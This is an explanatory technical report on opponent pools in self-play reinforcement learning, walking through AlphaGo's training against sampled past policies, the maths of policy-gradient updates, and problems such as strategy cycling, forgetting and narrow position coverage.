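# Opponent pools in self-play reinforcement learning: AlphaGo's use of past policies and how opponents are sampled

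## Self-play and the choice of opponent

Self-play trains a game-playing program against copies or earlier versions of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial, error and reward instead of by imitating correct answers. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea from work on checkers more than half a century ago to TD-Gammon, a program that reached expert level at backgammon.

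In self-play, the developers must choose which version of the program it trains against. The simplest choice is the current version. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that was the first to beat a human professional at full-sized Go without a handicap, instead played randomly selected earlier versions of itself in one stage of its training (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*). A store of earlier versions used as opponents is called an opponent pool. The reason for practising against these mostly weaker players depends on how the program learns.

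### Learning from wins and losses

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the general setting as a loop in which an agent picks an action and the environment returns a new observation. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In a board game, a policy gives the probability of each legal move in each position. Here the policy is usually a neural network, whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. In this report, *learner* means the policy whose weights are being trained.

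Go gives the learner very little to go on: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and nothing before the game is over. The policy gradient method gets by on that. The learner plays a whole game, choosing each move at random according to its own probabilities. Then the training program goes back over the game. If the learner won, the program nudges the weights so that each move the learner made becomes a little more likely in the position where it made it. If the learner lost, the nudge goes the other way. In symbols, for weights $\theta$, moves $a_t$ in positions $s_t$, and a result $z$ of +1 or −1:

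$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; z \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gives the move, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in weight space that raises this probability fastest. This is REINFORCE, the simplest version of the method.

The derivation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that every action in an episode gets the same final return, so a brilliant move in a lost game becomes less likely along with the blunder that lost it. This is a crude way to assign credit, but the method works because the errors average out. Suppose one move in a position wins 55 per cent of the games where the learner tries it, while the alternatives win 50 per cent. Over 1,000 games with the better move, 550 updates make it more likely and 450 make it less likely. For the alternatives, the increases and decreases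 cancel. The better move slowly becomes more likely, even though no one has worked out why it is better.

But the 55 per cent win rate depends on the opponent as well as the move. If the move is a trap that this particular opponent falls into, a more careful opponent might hold it to 40 per cent, and the same arithmetic would then make the move rarer. The choice of opponent therefore determines which moves the learner keeps, as well as how difficult the practice is.

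### A small game, solved completely

Go, chess and rock-paper-scissors are all two-player zero-sum games, meaning the two players' payoffs always add up to zero. In rock-paper-scissors, a win can be counted as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Against a player who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average of +1/4. Rock averages 0, and scissors −1/4. Always throwing paper is therefore the *best response*, the policy that scores highest against a given fixed opponent or mixture of opponents.

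A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players throw each shape a third of the time. Qin, Pang and Yu (2019) point out in *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models* that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same average payoff, called the value of the game, and that an equilibrium policy secures at least this value against any opponent. These properties make the concept useful in such games. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0.

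*Exploitability* is the distance from that ideal, measured as how much a best response can win against a policy compared with perfect play. The rock-heavy player has an exploitability of 1/4, and the player who mixes evenly has 0. Always throwing paper does best against the rock-heavy player, but it loses every game to someone who always throws scissors, so its exploitability is 1, the worst possible. Always throwing rock has the same exploitability. The even mixture can't be beaten on average, but it also averages 0 against the rock-heavy player. Low exploitability therefore limits a policy's average losses but doesn't ensure that it wins much against weak opponents.

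(Conventions differ slightly. *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) rates a pair of policies, one for each side, by the total gap to their best responses. Two rock-heavy players would score 1/2 on that scale.)

Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in Go. Go is a game of perfect information, meaning that both players see everything, so every position has a definite result if both sides play perfectly. Finding that result by exhaustive search would mean going through about $250^{150}$ sequences of moves, based on the figures that Silver and colleagues give for the number of legal moves and the length of a game. Computing an exact best response to a given Go policy is also infeasible. Researchers can instead train an attacker against the policy and measure how often it wins. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attacker may exist.

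### Why let a program play itself

An alternative to self-play is to train against a fixed set of existing opponents. Hernandez and colleagues note that this assumes good opponents exist and that they represent most of the ways somebody might play. The first assumption is false for a newly invented game. The second is hard to check even for old games, and if the set is too small, the learner may overfit to those few players and lose easily to others. Self-play needs no outside opponents, and only computing time limits the number of games it can generate.

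Playing opponents of similar skill also gives the learner more information. If a beginner loses 999 out of 1,000 games to a champion, nearly every move the beginner made, sensible or not, gets the same mark of −1, and the policy gradient can barely distinguish the good moves from the bad. A champion who only plays beginners has the same problem, with nearly every move marked +1. The result of an even game carries one bit of information, while the result of a game at odds of 99 to 1 carries about 0.08 of a bit. A copy of the learner is an even match by construction, and it stays one as the learner improves. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes the result as a natural curriculum, in which the opponents match each other in skill throughout.

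However, an evenly matched copy may not teach the learner much, because it has the same blind spots. If the learner never plays a certain kind of attack, the copy won't either, so the learner never has to defend against it.

### The opponent as part of the environment

The opponent's behaviour is effectively no different to the learner from the rules of the game, because together they determine the position the learner faces after each move. Murphy describes a family of multi-agent methods based on this view, in which each agent treats all the others as part of the environment and applies an ordinary single-agent algorithm.

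When the opponent is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change, this view is exactly right. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, write the step out. One averages over what the opponent might do, and the opponent disappears from the problem. For a one-move game the learner's reward for action $a$ becomes

$$\tilde r(a) = \sum_b \pi_{\text{opp}}(b)\, r(a, b)$$

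where $b$ runs over the opponent's actions and $r(a,b)$ is the payoff. With the rock-heavy player as opponent, this is the calculation above: paper is worth 1/4, rock 0, scissors −1/4, and these numbers never change. In a longer game the same averaging also applies to the positions that follow each move. What remains is a Markov decision process, the standard one-player problem of reinforcement learning, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the learner's action.

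In latest-only self-play, where the opponent is always the current version of the learner, this no longer holds. Suppose both sides start with the rock-heavy policy. Paper wins more often than it loses against this policy, so the update shifts weight from rock to paper, and the opponent changes in the same way because it is the same network. Say both now throw paper half the time and the other two shapes a quarter each. The expected value of paper falls from 1/4 to 0, and that of scissors rises from −1/4 to +1/4. The learner improved against its old opponent but now faces a different one. Rho and colleagues call this a continuously moving training objective. It causes theoretical as well as practical problems because, as Hernandez and colleagues note, the convergence guarantees of most reinforcement learning algorithms rely heavily on the environment being stationary, meaning that its behaviour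 does not change over time.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, consider self-play against only the latest policy effective in transitive games, where anyone who beats a strong player also beats the weaker players whom the strong player beats. They describe learning that goes round in circles as a problem in non-transitive games, such as rock-paper-scissors.

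Permanently freezing one opponent gives the learner a well-defined problem with a fixed solution, but that solution is a best response only to that opponent. It may do poorly against others, as the example of always throwing paper in rock-paper-scissors showed. Ideally, opponents stay fixed long enough for the learner to learn from them and are varied enough for what it learns to carry over to other opponents.

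### The opponent pool and its two decisions

An opponent pool is an attempt to get both. At intervals during training, the program saves a *snapshot*, a frozen copy of the learner's weights. The pool is the stored set of these snapshots, sometimes with other fixed players added, and before each game or batch of games the program draws an opponent from it. The snapshot's weights stay as they are while the learner's change. (The names vary in the literature. Hernandez and colleagues call the set a menagerie, Zhang and colleagues speak of a policy population, and *checkpoint* is a common word for a snapshot.)

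Hernandez and colleagues separate the design of an opponent pool into two decisions, which versions of the policy to store and which stored versions to use as opponents. In their formal framework, a function called the "curator" makes the first decision. It runs after each episode and may both add the current policy and discard old ones. A probability distribution over the stored versions governs the second. Latest-only self-play is the extreme case in which the pool contains only the current policy. Rho and colleagues, who train simulated robots to fence, box and play air hockey, add a snapshot to the pool every 2,000 updates. They select the newest snapshot with a fixed probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and divide the remaining probability evenly among the older ones.

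Hardware limits affect both decisions. Rho and colleagues run 4,096 games in parallel. Drawing a separate opponent for each game would need far too much graphics memory, so they split the games into ten groups, and the games in each group share one opponent.

With a pool, the learner's environment is fixed during any one game because the opponent is a frozen network. Across games, the opponent is drawn at random from the pool. Qin and colleagues observe that one can treat this random draw as a single opponent with a mixed strategy, which picks a policy before the game and keeps it until the end. As long as the pool and the drawing probabilities stay the same, the learner is solving a fixed one-player problem. Adding a snapshot changes that problem. If the pool has nine snapshots drawn with equal probability, adding a tenth changes the opponent in a tenth of the games, whereas in latest-only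 self-play every update changes it in all of them. A pool therefore slows the drift of the environment but doesn't stop it, and how much it slows depends on which snapshots are in the pool and how they are sampled.

### A pool is not a replay buffer

Qin and colleagues describe the pool as a buffer of the opponent's historical policies, which can be confused with the *replay buffer* that many reinforcement learning systems keep. A replay buffer stores records of single steps, each containing the situation, the action taken, the reward, and the situation that followed. A learning algorithm samples these records and learns from them again. An opponent pool instead stores whole networks, and the learner can learn from them only by playing new games against them.

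A snapshot can reply to a move that never came up during its training, because a policy gives probabilities for any position. A replay buffer contains only opponents' past replies to moves the learner has already tried. However, reusing a recorded game takes almost no computation, while a new game has to be computed in full.

Not every algorithm can use both a replay buffer and an opponent pool. The plain policy gradient method estimates how to improve the current policy from games that policy has just played, so it cannot use a replay buffer, as Murphy notes of such "on-policy" methods. It can still use an opponent pool, because the current policy chooses the learner's moves even when the opponent is an older policy. Other systems combine stored experience with play against past behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016), each agent stores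 its transitions in a memory, and the self-play games follow a scheme that makes the contents approximate what the agent would have experienced against the other players' average strategy. The contents depend on the mixture of opponents in those games, and the memory plays no part in choosing them.

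## How AlphaGo trained against its past versions

AlphaGo's developers trained its networks in three stages, and only the middle stage used an opponent pool. Silver and colleagues began by training a policy network to imitate human experts. They then improved a copy of it by playing it against its own earlier versions. Finally, they used the improved copy to generate games from which another network, the value network, learned to predict who would win from a given position. Below, *imitation network* means the policy network that copies human moves, and *self-play network* means its improved copy. (The paper's own terms are SL and RL policy network, for supervised and reinforcement learning.)

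### From human games to a value network

The imitation network learned from 160,000 games between strong human players, ranked 6 to 9 dan, on the online Go server KGS. For each position, training raised the probability of the move the human had chosen. On positions held back from training, the network predicted the human's move 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier result. This stage took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

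In the self-play stage, AlphaGo's network trained to win games rather than to predict expert moves, so the training target was the result of the game instead of the human's move. A network trained to copy humans also copies their mistakes, and its training counts a routine move as much as one that decides the game. The self-play stage took one day on 50 GPUs.

Training the value network took another week. The network takes a position and estimates the final result as a number between −1 and +1. When Silver and colleagues trained it on complete human games, it memorised them: its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so they add little information. The team therefore generated over 30 million new games and took one position from each. In each game, the imitation network played up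 to a randomly chosen point, the program chose the next move completely at random, and the self-play network played both sides to the end. With this data, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

Those games used no opponent pool because the finished self-play network played against itself. AlphaGo used the pool only in the one-day stage, which took about 3 per cent of the training time and produced 1.28 million games (10,000 iterations of 128 games each).

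### What happened in one iteration

The learner and its opponent both start with the weights of the imitation network. In each iteration, the learner plays 128 games in parallel against an opponent that the training program draws at random from the pool. The networks choose their moves without searching ahead. The program then scores the games, replays them, and makes one update to the learner's weights. Every 500 iterations, it adds a copy of the current weights to the pool. Silver and colleagues mention no rule for removing old versions.

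The update is the REINFORCE rule from the previous section with a baseline added:

$$\Delta\rho = \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T^i} \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}{\partial \rho}\,\bigl(z_t^i - v(s_t^i)\bigr)$$

The learner's weights are $\rho$, and $p_\rho(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)$ is the probability they give to the move $a_t^i$ in position $s_t^i$, at step $t$ of game $i$. The number of games $n$ is 128, and $T^i$ is the length of game $i$. The result $z_t^i$ is +1 or −1, from the point of view of the player to move at step $t$. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the weights move.

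The baseline $v(s_t^i)$ estimates the expected result from a position. Subtracting it from the actual result means that a move is reinforced only when the result is better than expected. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the learner wins nine games in ten from some position, so the average result is 0.8. Without a baseline, the update has a weight of +1 after a win and −1 after a loss. With a baseline of 0.8, these weights become +0.2 and −1.8. The average squared weight falls from 1 to 0.36, so the updates are much less noisy.

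The direction of the average update stays the same. The probabilities of all moves in a position add up to 1, so

$$\sum_a p_\rho(a \mid s)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a \mid s)}{\partial \rho} = \frac{\partial}{\partial \rho}\sum_a p_\rho(a \mid s) = 0,$$

and anything that depends only on the position cancels out when the learner chooses the moves.

Silver and colleagues went through the training pipeline twice. On the first pass they had no value network, so they set the baseline to zero. On the second they used the value network from the first pass as the baseline, and they report a small improvement without giving a figure. This baseline was imperfect because the network had learned from games between equal players, while many opponents in the pool were weaker than the learner. An inaccurate baseline of this kind removes less noise from the update but does not bias it.

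In pseudocode, with the learner's moves alone counted in the update:

```
rho  = sigma              # sigma: weights of the imitation network
pool = [sigma]            # assumed: the imitation network stays in the pool

for k = 1 to 10000:
    opponent = random choice from pool
    games = play 128 games, rho against opponent

    g = 0
    for each game in games:
        z = +1 if rho won, otherwise -1
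        for each position s where rho chose a move a:
            g = g + grad_log_p(rho, a, s) * (z - v(s))
    rho = rho + (alpha / 128) * g

    if k is a multiple of 500:
        add a frozen copy of rho to pool
```

The Methods section refers to "an opponent" for each batch of games, which suggests one draw per iteration. Qin and colleagues read it this way and contrast it with their own system, which draws a new opponent for every game. The textbook *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) also describes a loop in which the program plays a set of games, updates the network and only then picks the next opponent. Under both schemes the learner meets each version equally often in the long run, but with one draw per iteration, each update reflects the weaknesses of only one opponent.

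When AlphaGo's policy learned from self-play, its opponent was a randomly chosen earlier version, as Zhang and colleagues also describe. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (Zhong, Zhou and Peng, 2020) wrongly states that AlphaGo "always competes with the latest agent". The mistake may come from the games used to train the value network, in which the self-play network did play itself, but those games didn't change the policy. The mistake matters because the paper compares several ways of choosing opponents and treats the latest agent and a random past agent as separate methods, and AlphaGo belongs with the second.

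### Whose moves count

The formula is ambiguous about whether the update includes the opponent's moves. The inner sum runs over every step of the game, and $z_t^i$ is defined from the viewpoint of the player to move, so taken literally, the update includes both players' moves. *Neurohex* (2016), a paper on a program for the board game Hex, describes AlphaGo's training this way, as raising the probability of the winner's moves and lowering that of the loser's.

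The theory behind REINFORCE supports only the narrower version in the pseudocode. The method estimates how the learner's average result changes with its weights $\rho$. The opponent's weights are frozen, so its move probabilities do not depend on $\rho$ and contribute nothing to that change. In latest-only self-play, one network makes all the moves, so the program can learn from both sides.

With a pool, the literal version also moves the learner towards the old version's moves when the old version wins and away from them when it loses, which is closer to imitation. The baseline is no longer neutral for these moves, because the cancellation above requires that the learner's own probabilities generated them. The discrepancy would be slight for a recent snapshot, whose probabilities resemble the learner's, and larger for an old one. At the typical game length of 150 moves, the 128 games contain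 about 19,000 moves, and the discrepancy would affect the half that the opponents make.

Silver and colleagues do not specify this in the text, so anyone reproducing the procedure has to choose. The choice determines whether old versions serve only as opponents or also, in part, as examples.

### How often the learner met each version

We can work out from the schedule how much practice the learner had against each version if we assume that opponents were drawn uniformly and that the imitation network stayed in the pool as its first member. The paper does not specify whether either was the case.

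For the first 500 iterations the imitation network is then the only opponent. The learner plays 64,000 games against a player that never changes. For the next 500 iterations the pool has two members, then three, and so on up to 20 for the last 500. (The snapshot saved after iteration 10,000 comes too late to be used.) The expected number of iterations against the imitation network is

$$500\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1{20}\right) \approx 1{,}799,$$

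or 18 per cent of the run. For a later snapshot, the sum starts at the point where it joins the pool. The snapshot from iteration 9,500 is available only while the pool has 20 members, so the learner meets it in about 500/20 = 25 iterations.

| Version | Iterations spent in the pool | Expected iterations as opponent | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation network | 10,000 | 1,799 | 18.0% |
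| Snapshot from iteration 500 | 9,500 | 1,299 | 13.0% |
| Iteration 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,049 | 10.5% |
| Iteration 2,500 | 7,500 | 657 | 6.6% |
| Iteration 5,000 | 5,000 | 334 | 3.3% |
| Iteration 7,500 | 2,500 | 140 | 1.4% |
| Iteration 9,500 | 500 | 25 | 0.25% |

Uniform sampling from a growing pool therefore favours early versions over the whole run, because they are available for longer and the pool is smaller when they are added. Versions saved before iteration 5,000 supply the opponent in about 83 per cent of all iterations. Averaged over the run, the opponent is about 2,600 iterations older than the learner, and in the last 500 iterations the average gap is 5,000.

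The assumption that the imitation network stays in the pool affects how often the learner plays it, but hardly changes the overall share of early versions. If the imitation network left the pool when the first snapshot was added, the learner would play it in only 500 iterations. The snapshot from iteration 500 would then be the most frequent opponent, at about 1,774 iterations, and versions from before the midpoint would still be the opponents in 82 per cent of the run.

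Unlike AlphaGo, some later systems favor the newest snapshot. Rho and colleagues, for instance, set its probability separately, so that it doesn't shrink as the pool grows. If AlphaGo's developers had fixed that probability at one half, the learner would have met the snapshot from iteration 9,500 in about 250 of the last 500 iterations instead of 25.

AlphaGo's old versions were strong enough to be useful practice opponents. The finished self-play network won a little over 80 per cent of its games against the imitation network it started from, so each result still gave about 0.7 bits of information. This is a benefit of starting from human play, because a program that starts from random moves would fill the early part of its pool with players that it soon beats every time.

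### How good the self-play network was

That win rate of over 80 per cent is the most direct measure of what self-play achieved. The Elo scale converts rating differences into expected win rates. Silver and colleagues equate a 230-point gap with a 79 per cent win rate, or roughly one amateur dan rank, so one day of self-play added a little more than a rank.

However, this was not an independent test. If the calculation above is right, the learner had trained against the imitation network more than against any other opponent. Part of the margin could come from habits that work against that network in particular.

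The games against Pachi are better evidence, because Pachi was never in the pool. It was the strongest open-source Go program at the time, ranked 2 amateur dan on KGS, and it ran 100,000 simulated games before each move. The self-play network won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi without using search. Earlier networks trained only to predict moves won 11 per cent of theirs.

Most of the jump from 11 to 85 per cent probably came from the better imitation network. Silver and colleagues also report a separate tournament in which the imitation network, without search, won 55 per cent of its games against Pachi (95 per cent confidence interval 47 to 62). The comparison is inexact because Pachi ran 400,000 simulations per move in that tournament and was presumably stronger, so the gain from self-play may have been smaller than the 30 points between 55 and 85.

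### Where the self-play network ended up

The stronger network turned out to be the worse guide for AlphaGo's search. During a game, AlphaGo explores possible continuations in a search tree. When it decides which move to explore next, it adds a bonus to each move's estimated value:

$$u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $P(s,a)$ is the probability that a policy network gives to move $a$ in position $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried that move. The search rarely tries a move with a low probability unless the move evaluates well when tried.

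Suppose one network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The favourite's bonus drops below that of the untried third move after two visits with the first network, but only after about a hundred with the second. If the favourite is a mistake, the search takes longer to detect it with the second network.

Silver and colleagues write that the imitation network worked better inside the search than the self-play network, presumably because humans choose among a range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Gao (2020), in *Search and Learning Algorithms for Two-Player Games*, a doctoral thesis on Hex, likewise attributes the result to the self-play network's strong bias towards one move.

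AlphaGo played better, however, with a value network trained on the self-play network's games than with one trained on the imitation network's games. Silver and colleagues give no win rates for either comparison, so the sizes of both effects are unknown.

The program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 used the imitation network to suggest moves. To judge positions, it combined the value network with quick simulated games, played by a small, fast policy that had also learned from human moves. It did not contain the self-play network, so the opponent pool could have contributed to the victory only through the value network's training games.

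In the internal tournament, AlphaGo had a rating of 2,890 with the value network and 2,416 without it. That 474-point gain is the effect of having any value network at all. One trained on the imitation network's games would have provided some of the gain, and one trained on games from a self-play network without an opponent pool might have provided nearly all of it, or more.

### The experiment that is missing

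Silver and colleagues justify the pool by saying that drawing opponents from it "stabilizes training by preventing overfitting to the current policy". This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. It includes no run with the latest version as the only opponent, and no measurement of how stable training was with the pool.

The AlphaGo paper lists the opponent pool and the 500-iteration interval for adding policies to it only as settings, and reports no test of either, although the team tested many other parts of the system. They removed the value network, the simulated games and the policy network from the search in turn. They also varied the width of the imitation network, the number of its input features, and the number of processors.

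Gao ran something close to the missing comparison on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Gao compared self-play against only the latest version with an "AlphaGo-like" variant that picks a random former version as the opponent. Both methods used REINFORCE, started from the same imitation network, which had learned from a million moves by a strong Hex program, and ran for 400 iterations of 128 games. Every ten iterations, Gao measured the networks' win rate against Wolve, an older Hex program limited to looking one move ahead. The starting network won 13.2 per cent of games against Wolve on a 9×9 board and 4.6 per cent on an 11×11 board.

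The variant that trained against its past versions did better on both boards. The test opponent, Wolve, was an outside player, so the gain can't simply reflect practice against it. But the evidence is thin because the published curves show no error bands for these two methods, which makes it hard to tell whether the advantage is real or due to chance.

The Hex experiment also used a different kind of pool from AlphaGo's. Gao's training ended after 400 iterations, before AlphaGo's schedule would have saved its first snapshot. The past versions in Gao's pool must therefore have been much closer together in training time, and none was more than 400 iterations old. A good result with such a pool gives little evidence of the value of opponents that are 5,000 iterations behind.

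Silver and colleagues made a statement about stability but reported no finding in Go, although Gao calls the Hex result consistent with one. The Hex experiment, which first appeared in the workshop paper *Adversarial Policy Gradient for Alternating Markov Games*, is therefore independent evidence for the idea, not a replication.

Gao's paper mainly tested another remedy, a set of methods that keep the current network as the opponent but change how they score a move. After a game, the program picks one position and move, plays one or more extra games from there, and credits the move with the worst result instead of the average. The learner thus prepares for damaging replies even if its opponent seldom finds them. On both boards, these methods beat the variant that used former versions, even with a single extra game per move, though they needed that additional play.

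## What goes wrong when the opponent is always the latest version

AlphaGo's developers said that the opponent pool prevented "overfitting to the current policy". The phrase could describe several problems. A learner that always plays its latest version may cycle through the same strategies, beating each new opponent without getting stronger overall. It may lose the ability to beat opponents it no longer meets. It may also see too few kinds of position and play badly in unfamiliar ones.

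### Going round in circles

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors learner starts by always throwing rock, and each round of training finds the best response to the latest version. The first round produces paper, the second scissors and the third rock again, and the cycle repeats forever. Exploitability stays at its maximum of 1 throughout, even though each version wins every game against the one before and a chart of those results would suggest steady progress.

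Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, trace the problem to self-play's assumption that a version which beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption fails in games like rock-paper-scissors, where paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, but scissors loses to rock.

Smaller steps don't solve this. A common model of gradual learning is the replicator dynamic, in which the probability of an action grows faster the further its payoff is above the policy's average. When a rock-paper-scissors policy learns against itself in this way, the product of its three probabilities never changes. That product is 1/32 for a policy that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, but 1/27 for the even mixture, so the policy circles the even mixture and never reaches it.

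*Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same thing happens in other two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium mixes all the strategies. The policy stays at a constant distance from the equilibrium, or moves away from it when a computer simulates the process in discrete steps. Only the average of the policies over time converges, which is one reason to keep old versions.

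An opponent pool doesn't guarantee that training converges. In *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, Hammar and Stadler (2020) used an opponent pool to train an attacker and a defender on a small simulated computer network. Their method outperformed two baselines, but they still describe convergence as a challenge.

### Splitting results into skill and cycles

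Few games are as cyclic as rock-paper-scissors. Most combine differences in skill with cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any table of results in a symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part, which reflects skill, and a cyclic part.

Let $A_{ij}$ be player $i$'s win rate against player $j$ minus one half, so that an even match scores 0. Each player's skill rating is its average score against all $n$ players, including 0 against itself, and the cyclic part is whatever the ratings leave unexplained:

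$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j A_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + C_{ij}$$

Every row of $C$ sums to zero, so in the cyclic part a player's gains against some opponents equal its losses against others. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the same split to preferences between language-model outputs, proves that no other split satisfies these conditions.

AlphaGo's published results contain a cycle, as *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out. AlphaGo with the value network won 70 per cent of its games against a version with the policy network. The policy-network version won all its games against Zen, another Go program, and Zen won 60 per cent of its games against the value-network version. In percentage points relative to an even match, the ratings are +10 for the policy-network version, +3.3 for the value-network version and −13.3 for Zen.

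| Pairing | Actual score | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | +20 | −6.7 | +26.7 |
| Policy network against Zen | +50 | +23.3 | +26.7 |
| Zen against value network | +10 | −16.7 | +26.7 |

The ratings alone predict the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs, including these three, are wrong about the same two. But the cycle depends on Zen's 60 per cent, and it takes about a hundred games to distinguish that from an even match with reasonable confidence. The three players also work differently, so we can't infer from this example whether snapshots of a single network form cycles.

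A cyclic part doesn't always produce a cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes games in which one player narrowly beats two others, and the second player beats the third by a wide margin. Suppose the first player wins 55 per cent of games against each of the others, and the second wins 95 per cent against the third. The formula gives a cyclic part of 15 points, although the first player beats everyone. It also rates the second player above the first, because a big win over a weak opponent raises the average. For three players, a cycle appears only when the cyclic part is larger than every difference in rating that runs against it. In the AlphaGo example, the cyclic part is 26.7 points and the difference running against it is 16.7, so there is a cycle. Here, the cyclic part is smaller than the 20-point difference between the first player and the third.

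How well latest-only self-play works therefore depends on which part dominates. The table may not show this, because it could be missing the player that completes a cycle. For example, if the table contains only rock and paper, paper looks like the better player because scissors isn't there to beat it.

### How cyclic are real games?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In the proof, each player starts by placing stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identification number. Each half has about 180 points, so the order can encode around 1,000 bits. The players then look up the winner in a prearranged table, and the loser can resign. A program trained to win would be unlikely to play this way, so such cycles need not cause problems for self-play.

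They hypothesize more broadly that games people enjoy playing are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling. The shape is narrow at the bottom, among players who lose to everyone, wide in the middle, and narrow again among the strongest players.

To test this, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players per game, mostly by running search programs at different depths and with different random seeds. Some of the programs tried to lose. They recorded how the players fared against each other in a table, computed an equilibrium of it, grouped the strategies the equilibrium used into a cluster, removed them and repeated the process. A large cluster means that many strategies of similar strength counter one another. In the games they tested, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and Go, the clusters were largest at intermediate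 strength. But the Go boards were only 3×3 and 4×4, while the full game uses 19×19.

They also simulated learning on these tables, starting with a group of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replacing the oldest member with the weakest available strategy that beat the group on average. Small groups kept cycling through the same strategies. Above a critical size, the group reached the best strategy in almost every real game. In an artificial game with no cycles, a group of one was enough.

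Human games are consistent with this. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, collected over a billion online chess games and sampled 120,000 per month from Lichess, the largest source. Cycling peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 and declined among stronger players. Most players are also in that range, which might account for some of the peak. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar pattern in human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

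Bertrand and colleagues studied only strong players. They used 4.7 million Lichess games and, to reduce noise, kept only pairs of players who had met many times. With more than 80 meetings per pair, chess appeared fully transitive. StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, looked less transitive than chess even with more than 200 meetings per pair. These results are compatible with Sanjaya and colleagues' findings, since cycles could be common among average chess players and rare among experts.

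AlphaGo may have needed little protection against cycling. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that starting from human imitation puts a program higher up the spinning top, where there are fewer cycles to escape. AlphaGo's learner started from a network that could compete with a 2-dan program, whereas a learner that started with random moves would have had to pass through the wide middle. However, the evidence for this in Go comes from tiny boards, and the AlphaGo paper has no table of results between snapshots. Strong programs can also be vulnerable, since attackers later beat much stronger Go programs using play that amateurs could defeat.

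### Losing old skills

Forgetting can happen even in a game without cycles, where a single policy could beat every opponent. Qin and colleagues attribute it to how neural networks learn. Each update changes weights throughout the network, including those it used to beat earlier opponents.

Let $J_A$ be the learner's expected result against an old opponent A, and $J_B$ its expected result against a new opponent B. A small update of size $\eta$ that improves play against B changes the result against A by about

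$$\Delta J_A \approx \eta\, \nabla J_A \cdot \nabla J_B$$

If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, this number is negative and the learner gets worse against A. When the learner plays only the latest version of itself, it no longer plays A, so nothing corrects the decline.

If A is in the pool, some of the updates follow $\nabla J_A$ and counteract forgetting how to beat A. This effect is weak while the learner wins nearly every game against A, because it learns little from one-sided games, and becomes stronger once the learner starts to lose. A pool therefore works partly by repairing forgetting after it has begun, at a rate that depends on how often A is sampled.

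Bertrand and colleagues recount that AlphaStar's developers called self-play "more forgetful" in StarCraft II. Cycling and forgetting can look the same, since in both cases the learner loses to an opponent it used to beat. One way to tell them apart is to train a copy of the learner against both the old and new opponents. If the copy learns to beat both, the original had forgotten something. If it fails, the two opponents may require incompatible strategies, but the training may also have been too short or the network too small.

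### Seeing too few positions

The learner trains only on positions that come up in its games, and those depend on both players. Suppose an attack requires five unusual moves, and the current policy, playing as the opponent, makes each of them 5 per cent of the time when it has the chance. The whole sequence then comes up about three times in ten million games. AlphaGo's self-play stage had 1.28 million games, so its learner would probably never have faced such an attack. An opponent that played each move 30 per cent of the time would produce the attack about once in 400 games.

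The problem gets worse as training proceeds and the policy comes to favour a single move in each position, as AlphaGo's self-play network did. Because the same network plays both sides, both players' moves become less varied and the games reach a narrower range of positions. In positions that never come up, the network's move probabilities are side effects of updates from other positions.

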